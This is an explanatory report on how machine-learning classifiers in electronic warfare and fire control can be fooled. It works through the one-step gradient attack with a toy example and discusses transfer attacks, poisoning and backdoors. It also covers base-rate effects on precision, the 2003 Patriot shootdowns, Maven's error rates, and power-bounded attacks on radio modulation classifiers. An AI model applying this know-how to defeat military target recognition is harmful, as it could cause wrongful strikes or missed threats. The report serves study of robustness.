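# Adversarial resilience of AI in electronic warfare and fire control

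## What AI does in electronic warfare and fire control, and how it can be attacked

Electronic warfare is the contest over the electromagnetic spectrum, the range of frequencies on which radios, radars, satellite navigation and heat-seeking sensors depend. Each side senses the other's signals, disrupts them and protects its own. Fire control is the process of detecting a target, identifying it, tracking it, assigning a weapon to it and aiming that weapon. The two fields overlap because a fire-control system gets nearly all its information from sensors that an opponent can disrupt. Both have begun to use machine learning, mostly to recognise things. Adding a learned model to a fire-control system gives an opponent new ways to make the system fail, and the old ways still work.

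The US military divides electronic warfare into support, attack and protection, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022). Support means finding and cataloguing emissions. For example, a receiver on an aircraft picks up radar pulses, and an operator or a computer must then identify which radar sent them. Attack means using electromagnetic energy to degrade or deny the enemy's use of the spectrum, and protection means keeping one's own access to it. These activities can overlap. Jamming an air-defence radar is an attack, but it also protects the aircraft flying past, and it may do neither if the crew has misidentified the radar.

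### Where learned models work in 2026

In electronic warfare, machine learning is most advanced in identifying signals. In older systems, engineers store known threats in a library, an operator picks a countermeasure to suit the emitter, and the hardware runs it as a fixed sequence. Couture (2026), writing from industry in *Realizing cognitive EW in a single VPX slot*, objects that these systems have no countermeasure for a waveform nobody has seen before. Developers want learned models to handle such waveforms. In 2024 the US Air Force gave the Southwest Research Institute in Texas $6.4 million to develop algorithms that extract features from radar signals, group millions of pulses and pick out signals missing from the library.

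*AI and machine learning take center stage in electronic warfare* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2025), the trade magazine article that reports this contract, adds that full operational use of such tools "has not happened yet". That statement was already too strong three months later, when Deepwave (2026), a Philadelphia company, announced the delivery of early production units for a system that identifies and ranks threat signals, and said that the US Air National Guard already has the system on its F-16s. The announcement comes from the supplier and gives no error rates.

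People still write by hand much of the behaviour that determines how a system responds. Angry Kitten is a jamming pod that began as a training aid and is now headed for contested airspace as a weapon. When an adversary changes its radar tactics, government programmers rewrite the pod's techniques in days, instead of the months that a contract change would take, according to *NAWCWD engineers turned a threat simulator into an offensive electronic attack weapon* (2026), an article from DVIDS, the US military's media service. A learned system therefore has to outperform techniques that programmers can update within days, as well as the fixed sequences of older hardware.

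In fire control, learned models detect and identify targets. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, reviewed ten military and intelligence AI projects and found that automatic target recognition was the military's top priority, according to the news agency Report's *В США намерены расширить внедрение ИИ в боевые системы* (2026). The Army plans to fit its future infantry fighting vehicle, the XM30, with sensors that find and track hostile drones. Intelligence agencies already use AI to search satellite pictures and video for military objects. The Army is also adapting its "aided target recognition" software to drones; ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* reports a trial with an operational unit and a live flight test still to come. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always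 followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO report in which officials concede that such weapons and projects do not always follow the Pentagon's own AI guidelines.

Conventional software still handles most of the later steps in the chain. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Weapons Systems* (Chakour, 2022), a survey for the US Department of Defense, described conventional weapons as largely automated systems that follow preprogrammed rules, and treated learned guidance and control as promising research. The projects in Report's account cover finding targets, coordinating drones, cyber operations and advising commanders, but not aiming. This division makes sense because engineers have equations for the flight of a shell but not for what a tank looks like under a net. The exception is drones that recognise and strike a target without an operator, which Military & Aerospace Electronics counts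 among present capabilities. In these drones, an error in recognising the target can directly affect the steering.

### Classifiers and controllers

A classifier assigns an input to one of several classes. For example, it can take a train of radar pulses and output the type of radar that sent them, usually with a number between 0 and 1 that engineers read as confidence. A controller chooses actions over time, such as which frequency a radar uses next, which jamming technique to try, or how far to turn a fin. Engineers can write either one by hand or train it from data.

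As early as 2010, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a project to combine the work of a classifier and a controller in one system, called Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare. The system had to detect and characterise an unfamiliar radio signal, which is largely a classifier's job. As a controller, it then had to learn to jam the signal and judge from what followed whether the jamming had worked.

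A controller's action changes what its sensors receive next, so one bad choice can lead to several more, whereas a classifier's error on one input does not affect the next. This also lets an opponent mislead a controller through behaviour alone. For example, a radio operator who goes silent under ineffective jamming gives a learning jammer false evidence that the technique works.

### Five ways to cause an error

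Jamming means transmitting interference so that a receiver cannot recover the true signal. It requires no knowledge of the receiver's software, because the information is lost before the software can process it. Spoofing means transmitting a false signal that a receiver accepts as true, such as a satellite-navigation signal that yields the wrong position, or a radar echo with a false delay that makes an aircraft appear where there is none. A decoy is an object or signal made for the enemy to mistake for a real target, such as an inflatable tank.

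All three tricks exploit the physics of the sensor. A radar measures the delay and strength of an echo, which are not enough to identify the object that reflected it. Such tricks also work on human operators, and armed forces used them long before anyone trained a model.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that an attacker computes to make a particular model, or similar models, err. It exploits a weakness in the function the model has learned. The sensor still works properly, and a person looking at the same data would often notice nothing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in its taxonomy of attacks (NIST, 2025), classifies this as evasion because the attacker acts on a model that has already been trained. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters training samples, such as recordings of radio signals, so the fault is in place before the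 system enters service. A backdoor attack combines the two methods. The attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later shows the deployed model the same pattern to trigger the error.

A rough way to tell physical tricks from attacks on the model is to ask whether the trick would still work against a careful human or a quite different recogniser. Jamming clearly would. A perturbation usually fails against the human, though it may still work on another model. Decoys can be of either kind, since a cheap decoy needs only the features that one particular model weighs heavily, not those a human observer would check.

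Attackers do not always use mathematical optimisation. NIST describes a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial samples, which the fraudsters had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any optimisation.

### Why a small change can flip the answer

Training a model requires a loss function, J(θ, x, y), which measures how wrong the model's output is. Here θ is the model's adjustable weights, x is the input and y is the correct label. The training program computes the gradient of J with respect to θ, which is how fast the loss would change with each weight, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

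The same calculus runs equally well the other way round. Hold the weights fixed and take the gradient with respect to x, and the result gives, for every pixel or signal sample, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this into an attack of a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

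Here ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss J with respect to the input, "sign" keeps only the plus or minus of each gradient component, and ε is the largest change the attacker allows to any one input component. Every input component with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss.

A toy classifier shows the effect. Suppose that it separates "hostile" from "harmless" aircraft on the basis of 1,000 measurements, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It multiplies 500 of them by +0.1 and the other 500 by −0.1, and adds everything up. A positive total s means hostile. For one hostile aircraft, the measurements with positive weights average 0.52 and those with negative weights average 0.48, so

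s = (500 × 0.1 × 0.52) − (500 × 0.1 × 0.48) = 26 − 24 = 2.

The usual conversion of a score into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), gives 0.88 for "hostile", and the loss, log(1 + e⁻ˢ), is 0.13. The gradient of that loss is about −0.012 for every measurement with a positive weight and +0.012 for every one with a negative weight. With ε = 0.05, the attack therefore subtracts 0.05 from each of the former group and adds 0.05 to the rest. The averages become 0.47 and 0.53, and

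s = 23.5 − 26.5 = −3.

The probability of "hostile" drops to 0.05 and the loss rises to 3.05. The model now classifies the aircraft as harmless, although no measurement has changed by more than 5% of its range.

Random errors of the same size would not have had this effect. If each measurement shifted up or down by 0.05 at random, most of the shifts would cancel and the score would typically move by about 0.16. The attack moves it by 5 because all 1,000 shifts push the score in the same direction. In general, with n inputs, weights of average size m and shifts of size ε, the worst-case change is ε·m·n, whereas the random change grows only with the square root of n. Having many inputs lets the classifier work from small differences between averages, but it also lets an attacker combine many small shifts into a large one. A classifier can therefore pass any number of trials with random noise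 and still be vulnerable to a computed perturbation.

Real models have also proved vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of attacked ones, with ε at a quarter of the full range from black to white. That is a large ε, but the digits are almost pure black and white, and people can easily read the altered images. An ε of 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, was enough to change a deep network's answer on a colour photograph. Training with random noise hardly helped. A digit network trained with random changes to every pixel, of the same size as the attack's, still misclassified 86.2% of attacked images, compared with 89.4% for one trained without the noise.

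Deep networks are not linear, so it is less clear why the attack works on them. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that they behave almost linearly around any given input, because their designers choose nearly linear parts to make training easier. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called this the generally accepted explanation but argued for a different one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the premise directly and found that an image and its attacked version lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network's output bends more often along the direction of the attack than along a random direction. The arithmetic above is therefore exact for the toy model, but for deep networks its justification is disputed, even though the attack works very well in practice.

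### What the attacker knows, can change and wants

The 99% figure is for an attacker who has the model's weights and can edit every pixel. We need a threat model, a description of what the attacker knows, can change and wants, to judge whether a result carries over to a battlefield.

Researchers distinguish white-box attacks, made with full knowledge of the model, from black-box attacks, made without access to its workings. The one-step attack is white-box because it requires the model's gradient. Testers use white-box attacks mainly to measure the worst case. In the usual black-box setting, the attacker can submit inputs and see the model's outputs, and NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical, but its reasoning assumes an interface open to ordinary users, as with a commercial cloud service, and an enemy's radar-warning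 receiver has no such interface.

A military attacker is left mainly with transfer attacks. The attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, computes perturbations against it and hopes that they also work on the original. They often do, but less reliably than on the substitute. When Goodfellow and colleagues computed perturbed images of digits on a hardened network and showed them to an ordinary one, the ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of them, less than half the rate for images computed directly on an ordinary network. Captured equipment would narrow the gap between transferred and direct attacks. In "gray-box" cases, the attacker has partial knowledge of the model, such as its design but not its weights.

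Laboratory studies commonly let the attacker edit the model's numerical input directly. An opponent in the field controls only a transmitter, a coat of paint or a route, and any change must survive distance, viewing angle, weather and the receiver's processing. For radio signals, researchers therefore measure a perturbation by its power. These restrictions are serious, but attacks can still work under them. For example, researchers have misled a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers.

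In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an essay for a NATO air power centre, Alhajjar (2022) argues that military systems should be trusted less than civilian ones because enemies have the time and motive to prepare adversarial attacks, and because armed forces most want to send machines into places the enemy controls. The essay's military examples are hypothetical, so it establishes only opportunity and motive.

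Its examples illustrate the two things an attacker may want. The classifier can miss a real target, as when it takes an enemy fighter for a bird, or report a false one, as when it takes a friendly vehicle for a hostile one and the defender may fire on it. Missed targets are generally easier to cause by perturbation, because the attacker owns the fighter and can alter it, whereas the defender controls the friendly vehicle. Decoys are the natural tool for creating false targets. A flood of them may work even if the defender never fires, because a crew that gets an alarm every minute will stop heeding alarms.

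### Precision, recall and robust accuracy

Missed targets and false ones call for separate measures. Precision is the share of a system's positive identifications that are correct. (Accuracy of aim is a separate matter.) Recall is the share of real targets that the system identifies. In symbols, with TP for true positives, FP for false positives and FN for false negatives:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

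recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Suppose that 10,000 objects pass a sensor and 100 of them are hostile. The classifier flags 90 of the hostile objects, a recall of 90%, and 2% of the 9,900 harmless ones, which makes 198 false alarms. Its accuracy, the share of all objects classified correctly, is 98%, but its precision, the share of flagged objects that are hostile, is only 31% (90 of 288). These errors occur without any interference from an opponent, and accidents with automated air defence show how much harm a single false alarm can do. If half of the 10,000 objects were hostile, the same error rates would give a precision of 98%. Precision measured on a test range full of targets is therefore a poor guide to precision in airspace full of airliners.

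Engineers can usually raise precision, at some loss of recall, by requiring higher confidence before the system labels anything hostile. This does not protect against adversarial perturbations. One of the digit-recognition networks that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked gave its wrong answers with an average confidence of 97.6%, so a stricter threshold would have let most of them through.

Evaluating a model therefore requires measuring its robust accuracy, the share of inputs it classifies correctly while under a specified attack. The classifier of 3s and 7s had an ordinary accuracy of 98.4% and a robust accuracy of 1%. But a model can also have high robust accuracy and be useless. A program that labels every one of the 10,000 objects harmless is right 99% of the time, and its robust accuracy is also 99% because no perturbation can change its output. Yet it never finds a target, so its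 recall is zero.

The word "specified" matters in that definition because, as NIST notes, researchers have a history of publishing defences that they had tested only against weak attacks and that stronger attacks then broke. The choice of attack also affects how far robustness and accuracy on clean images appear to improve together. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit-recognition network on attacked images with their correct labels, its error rate under attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and its error rate on clean images fell slightly, to below 1%. But they measured the gain under attack with the same one-step method that they had used to produce the training images. NIST, drawing on another decade of results, describes the trade-off between robustness and accuracy as inherent.

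## Misidentification in automated air defence and target recognition

An air-defence battery can shoot down a friendly aircraft even when its radar works, its software runs as written and no enemy interferes. US Army crews using Patriot, a ground-based system of radars, computers and interceptor missiles, did this twice during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot's software followed written rules and did not use models trained on data. Armed forces have since used trained models for similar tasks, and those models have made some of the same mistakes.

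### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Before dawn on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew. The jet had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet. The battery's computer had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's emissions and so threatens the battery itself. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry, the computer's criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected the known threat from Iraq.

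The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent the aircraft an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in compliance with their rules of engagement.

The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. The battery could send challenges in the encrypted Mode 4, but it lacked the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery and had a poor picture of other air traffic. The missing IFF reply gave the crew no independent check on the symbol, because the computer had already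 counted it among the signs of a hostile missile.

The Army had trained Patriot crews to fire early and to trust the system. Their training had focused on generic threats and neglected false alarms. Yet waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. Three minutes passed between classification and destruction, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. A US Central Command (CENTCOM) report quoted by FlightGlobal described the operators as newly trained, while the British board called them fully trained. Both descriptions may be right, since the board criticised the content of the training.

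On 2 April, two Patriot batteries mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and shot it down, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* (NBC News) reports that soldiers violated standard launch procedures and that the published summary did not explain the misidentification. One crew followed the rules and others broke them, with the same result, so procedural violations cannot be the whole explanation.

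The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, looked for causes in the campaign as a whole. In 30 days, Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1. Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, which would suit a heavy missile attack but poorly suited airspace with so many friendly aircraft. The 60 fire units may have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft, so even a very improbable failure could lead to a shootdown. The board also found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises.

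It recommended repairing Mode 4, improving the picture that air-defence units share, giving operators more oversight and control, and providing safe corridors for returning aircraft. In Britain, the head of the RAF's Strike Command asked for an IFF check with every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

### What carries over to learned models

After an accident, engineers can find a written criterion that was too broad and tighten it, but they cannot do this with a neural network, whose criteria are spread over its weights. A learned model might still have done better in 2003. If it had been trained on recorded flights of both Tornados and anti-radiation missiles, in conditions like those over Kuwait, it could have picked up differences that no programmer had written down. However, recordings of an enemy's missiles are hard to obtain.

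A network would have had just as few real targets to identify. Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft. If each counts as one positive identification, precision was 9 out of 11, or 82%, even though Patriot shot down only about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties. The 82% describes the computers and crews together, because it excludes any false alarm on which a crew held fire.

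### How rare targets produce false alarms

Suppose a radar follows 1,000 tracks, of which 5 are hostile. A classifier detects 99% of the hostile tracks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. On average it flags 4.95 hostile tracks and 9.95 harmless ones, so its precision is 4.95 / 14.9, or about 33%.

In general, let π be the share of tracks that are hostile (the base rate), r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless tracks that the classifier flags. Then

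precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Better detection barely helps. Raising r from 99% to 100% lifts precision from 33.2% to 33.4%. The false-alarm rate matters far more:

| False-alarm rate | Hostile tracks flagged | Harmless tracks flagged | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.026% | 4.95 | 0.26 | 95% |
| 1% | 4.95 | 9.95 | 33% |
| 5% | 4.95 | 49.75 | 9% |

A precision of 95% thus allows about one false alarm in 3,800 harmless tracks. Testers would have to run about 11,500 harmless tracks without a false alarm to be 95% sure that the true rate was no higher, and those tracks would have to resemble the ones the system would later process in war.

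The bottom row of the table shows how an opponent could exploit the classifier. If deception raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 5%, the classifier still finds 99% of the hostile tracks, but the crew now gets about 55 alarms instead of 15, and 50 of them are false. A test that measured only recall would not detect this damage, because the opponent has not hidden any hostile tracks.

A second, independent check can recover much of the lost precision. Suppose another sensor has the same 99% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate, makes unrelated errors and examines only the tracks that the first classifier flagged. In the original example, it would pass an average of 4.90 hostile tracks and 0.10 harmless ones, for a precision of 98%. IFF ought to provide such a check. The gain is smaller when both checks share a cause of error, as they did with the Tornado.

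### Learned recognition in unfamiliar conditions

The 1% in that example is an assumption, and learned target recognition has sometimes done far worse. In December 2021, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, about a recent test. Developers first gave an experimental program data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then data from another sensor that looked almost straight down for several missiles. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" while its stated confidence was 90%, and he blamed the training data.

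Air Force Times wrote in 2026 that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", but the original account describes a test in which the sensor and viewing angle had changed, not combat. Simpson's figures are also rough, and the report does not give the number of trials. They are good evidence that a change of viewpoint can severely reduce a recogniser's accuracy, but not of a typical error rate for military AI.

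Missy Cummings, a researcher and former naval aviator whose work the 2021 report cites, calls such models brittle because they fail outside the narrow conditions of their training. Photographing Russian or Chinese missiles from every angle is much harder than filming more pedestrians for driverless cars, so military developers increasingly generate artificial images from the real ones they have.

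Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017, uses computer vision to find objects in drone and satellite imagery. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeated, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. These percentages do not separate missed objects from false detections, so we cannot calculate precision from them.

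*Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, says that the algorithms struggled in Ukraine with snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had blown off, but it gives no success rate for either. It also says that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, because people there appeared against green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground.

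The same review reports that Maven still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine. At that rate, it would make 4,000 incorrect detections over an area of 20 by 20 kilometres. If the area held 200 real military vehicles, a number assumed for illustration, and Maven found every one, fewer than 5% of its detections would be correct. For most detections to be correct, the area would have to hold more than 4,000 vehicles.

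All these figures are now out of date. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong when it started in Somalia, but that it later improved. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the system, a software platform that displays the detections, has improved dramatically since a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024. In those exercises, about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in Iraq. That comparison measures productivity, however, and CSIS gives no accuracy figures.

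The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which has produced computer-vision models for Maven, has begun to set standards for them. Its director, Vice Admiral Whitworth, announced the first two accreditations in May 2025 and said that the models' delay in producing detections had improved by 80% in a year (Whitworth, 2025, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*). NGA's web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists matching or exceeding human detection and classification as an aim, which suggests that the agency has not yet achieved it.

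### Calibration

A wrong identification does less harm if it comes with a warning. A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that nine in ten of the identifications it makes with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. In symbols, for every confidence level p,

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

Testers check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy by sorting its identifications into bands of similar confidence and comparing the average confidence in each band with the share that were correct. In Simpson's test, the overall gap was about 65 percentage points.

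Calibration is different from accuracy. A model that assigns a 0.5% chance of being hostile to each of the 1,000 tracks in the example above is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it cannot tell one track from another. A crew needs a model that separates hostile from harmless tracks and also gives calibrated probabilities.

Suppose that a commander considers shooting down a friendly aircraft four times as bad as letting a hostile missile through. Firing then makes sense only when the probability that the track is hostile exceeds 80%, the point at which a 20% chance of the worse error balances an 80% chance of the lesser one. A stated confidence of 0.9 exceeds that threshold, but if only a quarter of such identifications are correct, firing is a serious mistake by the commander's own standard. A crew could look for other evidence if it had an hour, but with only a minute it mostly has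 to accept the stated confidence or, as with Patriot, a symbol that shows the track's class but not how doubtful the classification was.

A model can also lose its calibration when the share of hostile tracks changes, even if targets look the same. If a model is perfectly calibrated on a test range where half the tracks are hostile, a score of 0.9 there means that the evidence favours "hostile" by 9 to 1. In airspace where only 5 tracks in 1,000 are hostile, the prior odds are 5 to 995, and the same evidence raises them to 45 to 995, a probability of about 4%. Engineers can correct the score if they know the new base rate, but in a war it may change from one hour to the next. They can also adjust scores using labelled examples, though this works only while new inputs resemble those examples.

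### Fewer operators and faster decisions

Twenty years after the Defense Science Board wanted more operator involvement, the US Army wanted fewer operators. In March 2025 Major General Frank Lozano, who ran the Army's missile and space programmes, told Defense News (*Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome*, 2025) that he wanted "AI-enabled fire control" to reduce manpower in a planned missile defence of the United States. The Army would first write down what each operator does at each terminal of a fire-control centre, then identify the data behind the operators' decisions and program algorithms to make those decisions. At certain points the software would have to return the decision to a human.

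That return requires good calibration if only doubtful cases go to a human, but not if certain kinds of decision always do. If the stated confidence in Simpson's test was consistently near 90%, a rule that passed on cases below, say, 80% would have sent few of the errors to a human.

Defense One's *The Army wants AI to help man artillery and air defense units* (2025) reported that Lozano was still waiting for the technology to advance as of October 2025. He expected AI to allow "minimal manning" in some engagement centres, with people spending less time on the task. The article also identified a problem: people who have relied on AI to watch the battlefield must be brought up to date when they have to make a decision. The isolated Patriot crew of 2003 had a similar problem, though missing equipment caused it.

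Guns on ground robots raise the same issue at shorter range. At an exercise in Morocco in May 2026, a driverless vehicle carried a machine gun that a human fired by remote control. Its maker told CBS News (*AI warfare is here*, 2026) that the machine could in principle decide when to fire. CBS News reports no test of how well the machine would choose targets.

Human approval is the usual safeguard, but its value depends on what the human has time to check. CBS News quotes an officer at the exercise as saying that a decision that might once have taken two or three hours took three minutes. Whitworth said that Army leaders wanted units to make a thousand decisions an hour, choosing and dismissing targets. A cell of 20 people sharing that work would have 72 seconds of one person's time per decision, close to what the Patriot crew had. Kraus quotes an officer in Manson's book who described agreeing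 with Maven's conclusions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Doing so would be sensible if nearly all the detections were correct, but at a precision of 33% it would mean approving two false targets for every real one.

Reliance on software can also mislead analysts who have more time. The US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe it was carrying nuclear components to Iran, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target*. The system had drawn on intercepted signals and public data.

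Better recognition would not prevent every wrongful strike. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, an American cruise missile hit a primary school in Minab and killed at least 168 people. Air Force Times reports, citing sources briefed on preliminary findings, that Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from outdated intelligence. The school stood beside a naval installation and had once been inside its perimeter. Former military officials blamed people rather than AI, and the Pentagon had not officially explained the strike when the article appeared. A model that recognised every building correctly could still have forwarded a target whose use had changed years before.

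### Errors that automation can prevent

Patriot's record against ballistic missiles supports the case for automation. Its crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. In a heavy attack, a crew that deliberated over every track might lose the people it was protecting, and the board accepted that such attacks call for a largely automatic protocol. It objected to using that protocol when friendly objects in the air outnumbered hostile ones by 4,000 to one.

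People also misidentify aircraft. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The crew had mistaken the jet for an anti-ship cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The U.S. Navy blamed poor joint training, a lack of cohesion in the carrier group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, where people should have challenged the decision. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts that a voice call came in saying "Stop shooting at us," and that word of possible friendly fire spread for minutes while nobody gave an order.

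In March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15Es during Iranian attacks. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* later reported that a Kuwaiti fighter was suspected. If that is right, a pilot may have made the mistake, with no Patriot-style battery involved.

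A member of the Maven team who had witnessed a friendly-fire incident in 2011 told Manson that an algorithm "would never have taken that shot" and that a machine "can't be worse than a human". The first claim is a guess about a single case, and the second is false as a general statement, since Maven scored 60% against the analysts' 84%. A Google engineer who opposed the company's work on Maven objected that people who say AI will save lives do not specify how. Kraus replies that AI can do so by quickly spotting civilians and warning signs that people might miss, but considers the net effect on civilian deaths unclear.

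Manson's book has an example of what Kraus means. As US forces were about to launch a drone strike, an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to spot him, but when the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second.

A detector used in this way needs much less precision than one that selects targets. If it mistakes a bush for a shepherd and warns a crew to hold fire, the crew loses a few seconds and perhaps the chance to strike. In a system that proposes targets, the same kind of error could make a bush or a person a target. Holding fire is dangerous when the track really is an incoming missile, so the argument for automatic warnings is stronger for a planned drone strike than for a battery defending itself.

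## Attacks on classifiers of radio signals

The misidentifications described so far were accidental. An opponent has an obvious way to try to cause them deliberately in a radio receiver, because anyone with a transmitter can add energy to what the receiver measures. Researchers have studied such attacks mainly on modulation classification, the task of identifying how a radio signal encodes information.

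A transmitter encodes information by varying a carrier wave, and the scheme it uses is called the modulation. Binary phase-shift keying (BPSK) switches the wave between two phases, one for 0 and one for 1. QPSK uses four phases and 8PSK eight, while QAM16 varies the wave's strength as well as its phase to get 16 combinations. A receiver records the wave as a series of paired numbers, I and Q, which together give its strength and phase at each instant. The classifier takes a short run of these pairs and identifies the modulation. Wong, Clark and colleagues (2020) survey machine learning for radio in *The RFML Ecosystem*. They count modulation classification among its most mature uses and note that commercial products already include it.

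*Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning* (Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller, 2019) describes a jammer that uses a classifier to find BPSK signals, because many protocols use BPSK for the preamble at the start of each packet. If the preamble is corrupted, the whole packet is lost. The sender can evade the jammer by altering its BPSK signal so that the classifier takes it for QPSK but the intended receiver can still decode it. The "attacker" in this literature is therefore often a sender trying to get a message through.

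### The 2018 experiment

In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, Sadeghi and Larsson (2018) attacked a published classifier using a public data set of 220,000 simulated signals. The set covers 11 modulation types at 20 levels of background noise, with 1,000 signals for each combination. Each signal consists of 128 I/Q pairs, or 256 numbers. The classifier was a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters along its input. Half of the signals were used for training and half for testing.

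For each signal x, they looked for the weakest perturbation r that changes the label:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to label(x + r) ≠ label(x)

Here ‖r‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squares of r's components, so its square is proportional to the perturbation's power. The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues caps the change to each number separately. A cap on total power suits radio better because a transmitter has to supply that power.

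An exact solution is hard to find, so the search approximates one. For each wrong label, it uses the gradient to find the direction in which a small change most favours that label. It first tries a step half the maximum allowed size, then increases the step if the label has not changed and reduces it if it has, until it finds approximately the smallest step that works in that direction. It keeps the weakest successful perturbation across all the wrong labels. A weaker perturbation in some other direction might also work, so the results understate what a perfect attacker could achieve.

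Sadeghi and Larsson introduced two measures of a perturbation's strength. The perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) is the perturbation's power divided by the signal's, and the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) is its power divided by that of the background noise. Engineers already use the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), and the three are related by

PNR = PSR × SNR

because the signal's power cancels. Radio engineers usually state such ratios in decibels (dB), ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, so that 10 dB means ten times the power, 0 dB means equal power and −10 dB means a tenth. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, which gives

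PNR [dB] = PSR [dB] + SNR [dB]

Suppose the SNR is 10 dB, with a signal of 10 units of power and noise of 1 unit. A perturbation with a tenth of the signal's power also has 1 unit. Its PSR is −10 dB and its PNR is −10 + 10 = 0 dB, so it is as strong as the noise. At an SNR of 18 dB, the same perturbation would be 8 dB above the noise, or about six times as strong, and much easier to notice.

Sadeghi and Larsson regard a perturbation as practically imperceptible if it is no stronger than the noise. This threshold is a little generous, since in the worked case the perturbation would raise the unexplained power at the receiver from 1 unit to 2. But an operator could easily attribute the increase to a somewhat worse channel.

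At each of the three signal-to-noise ratios plotted, the classifier got every signal wrong once the perturbation was as strong as the noise. Perturbations with a tenth of the noise's power or less still reduced its accuracy considerably.

### How much better than noise?

The arithmetic from the toy example with 1,000 measurements also applies to a linear classifier with 256 inputs. The best-aimed perturbation would move its score √256 = 16 times as far as random noise of equal power typically does. A noise jammer would therefore need 256 times the power, or 24 dB more, to typically move the score as far.

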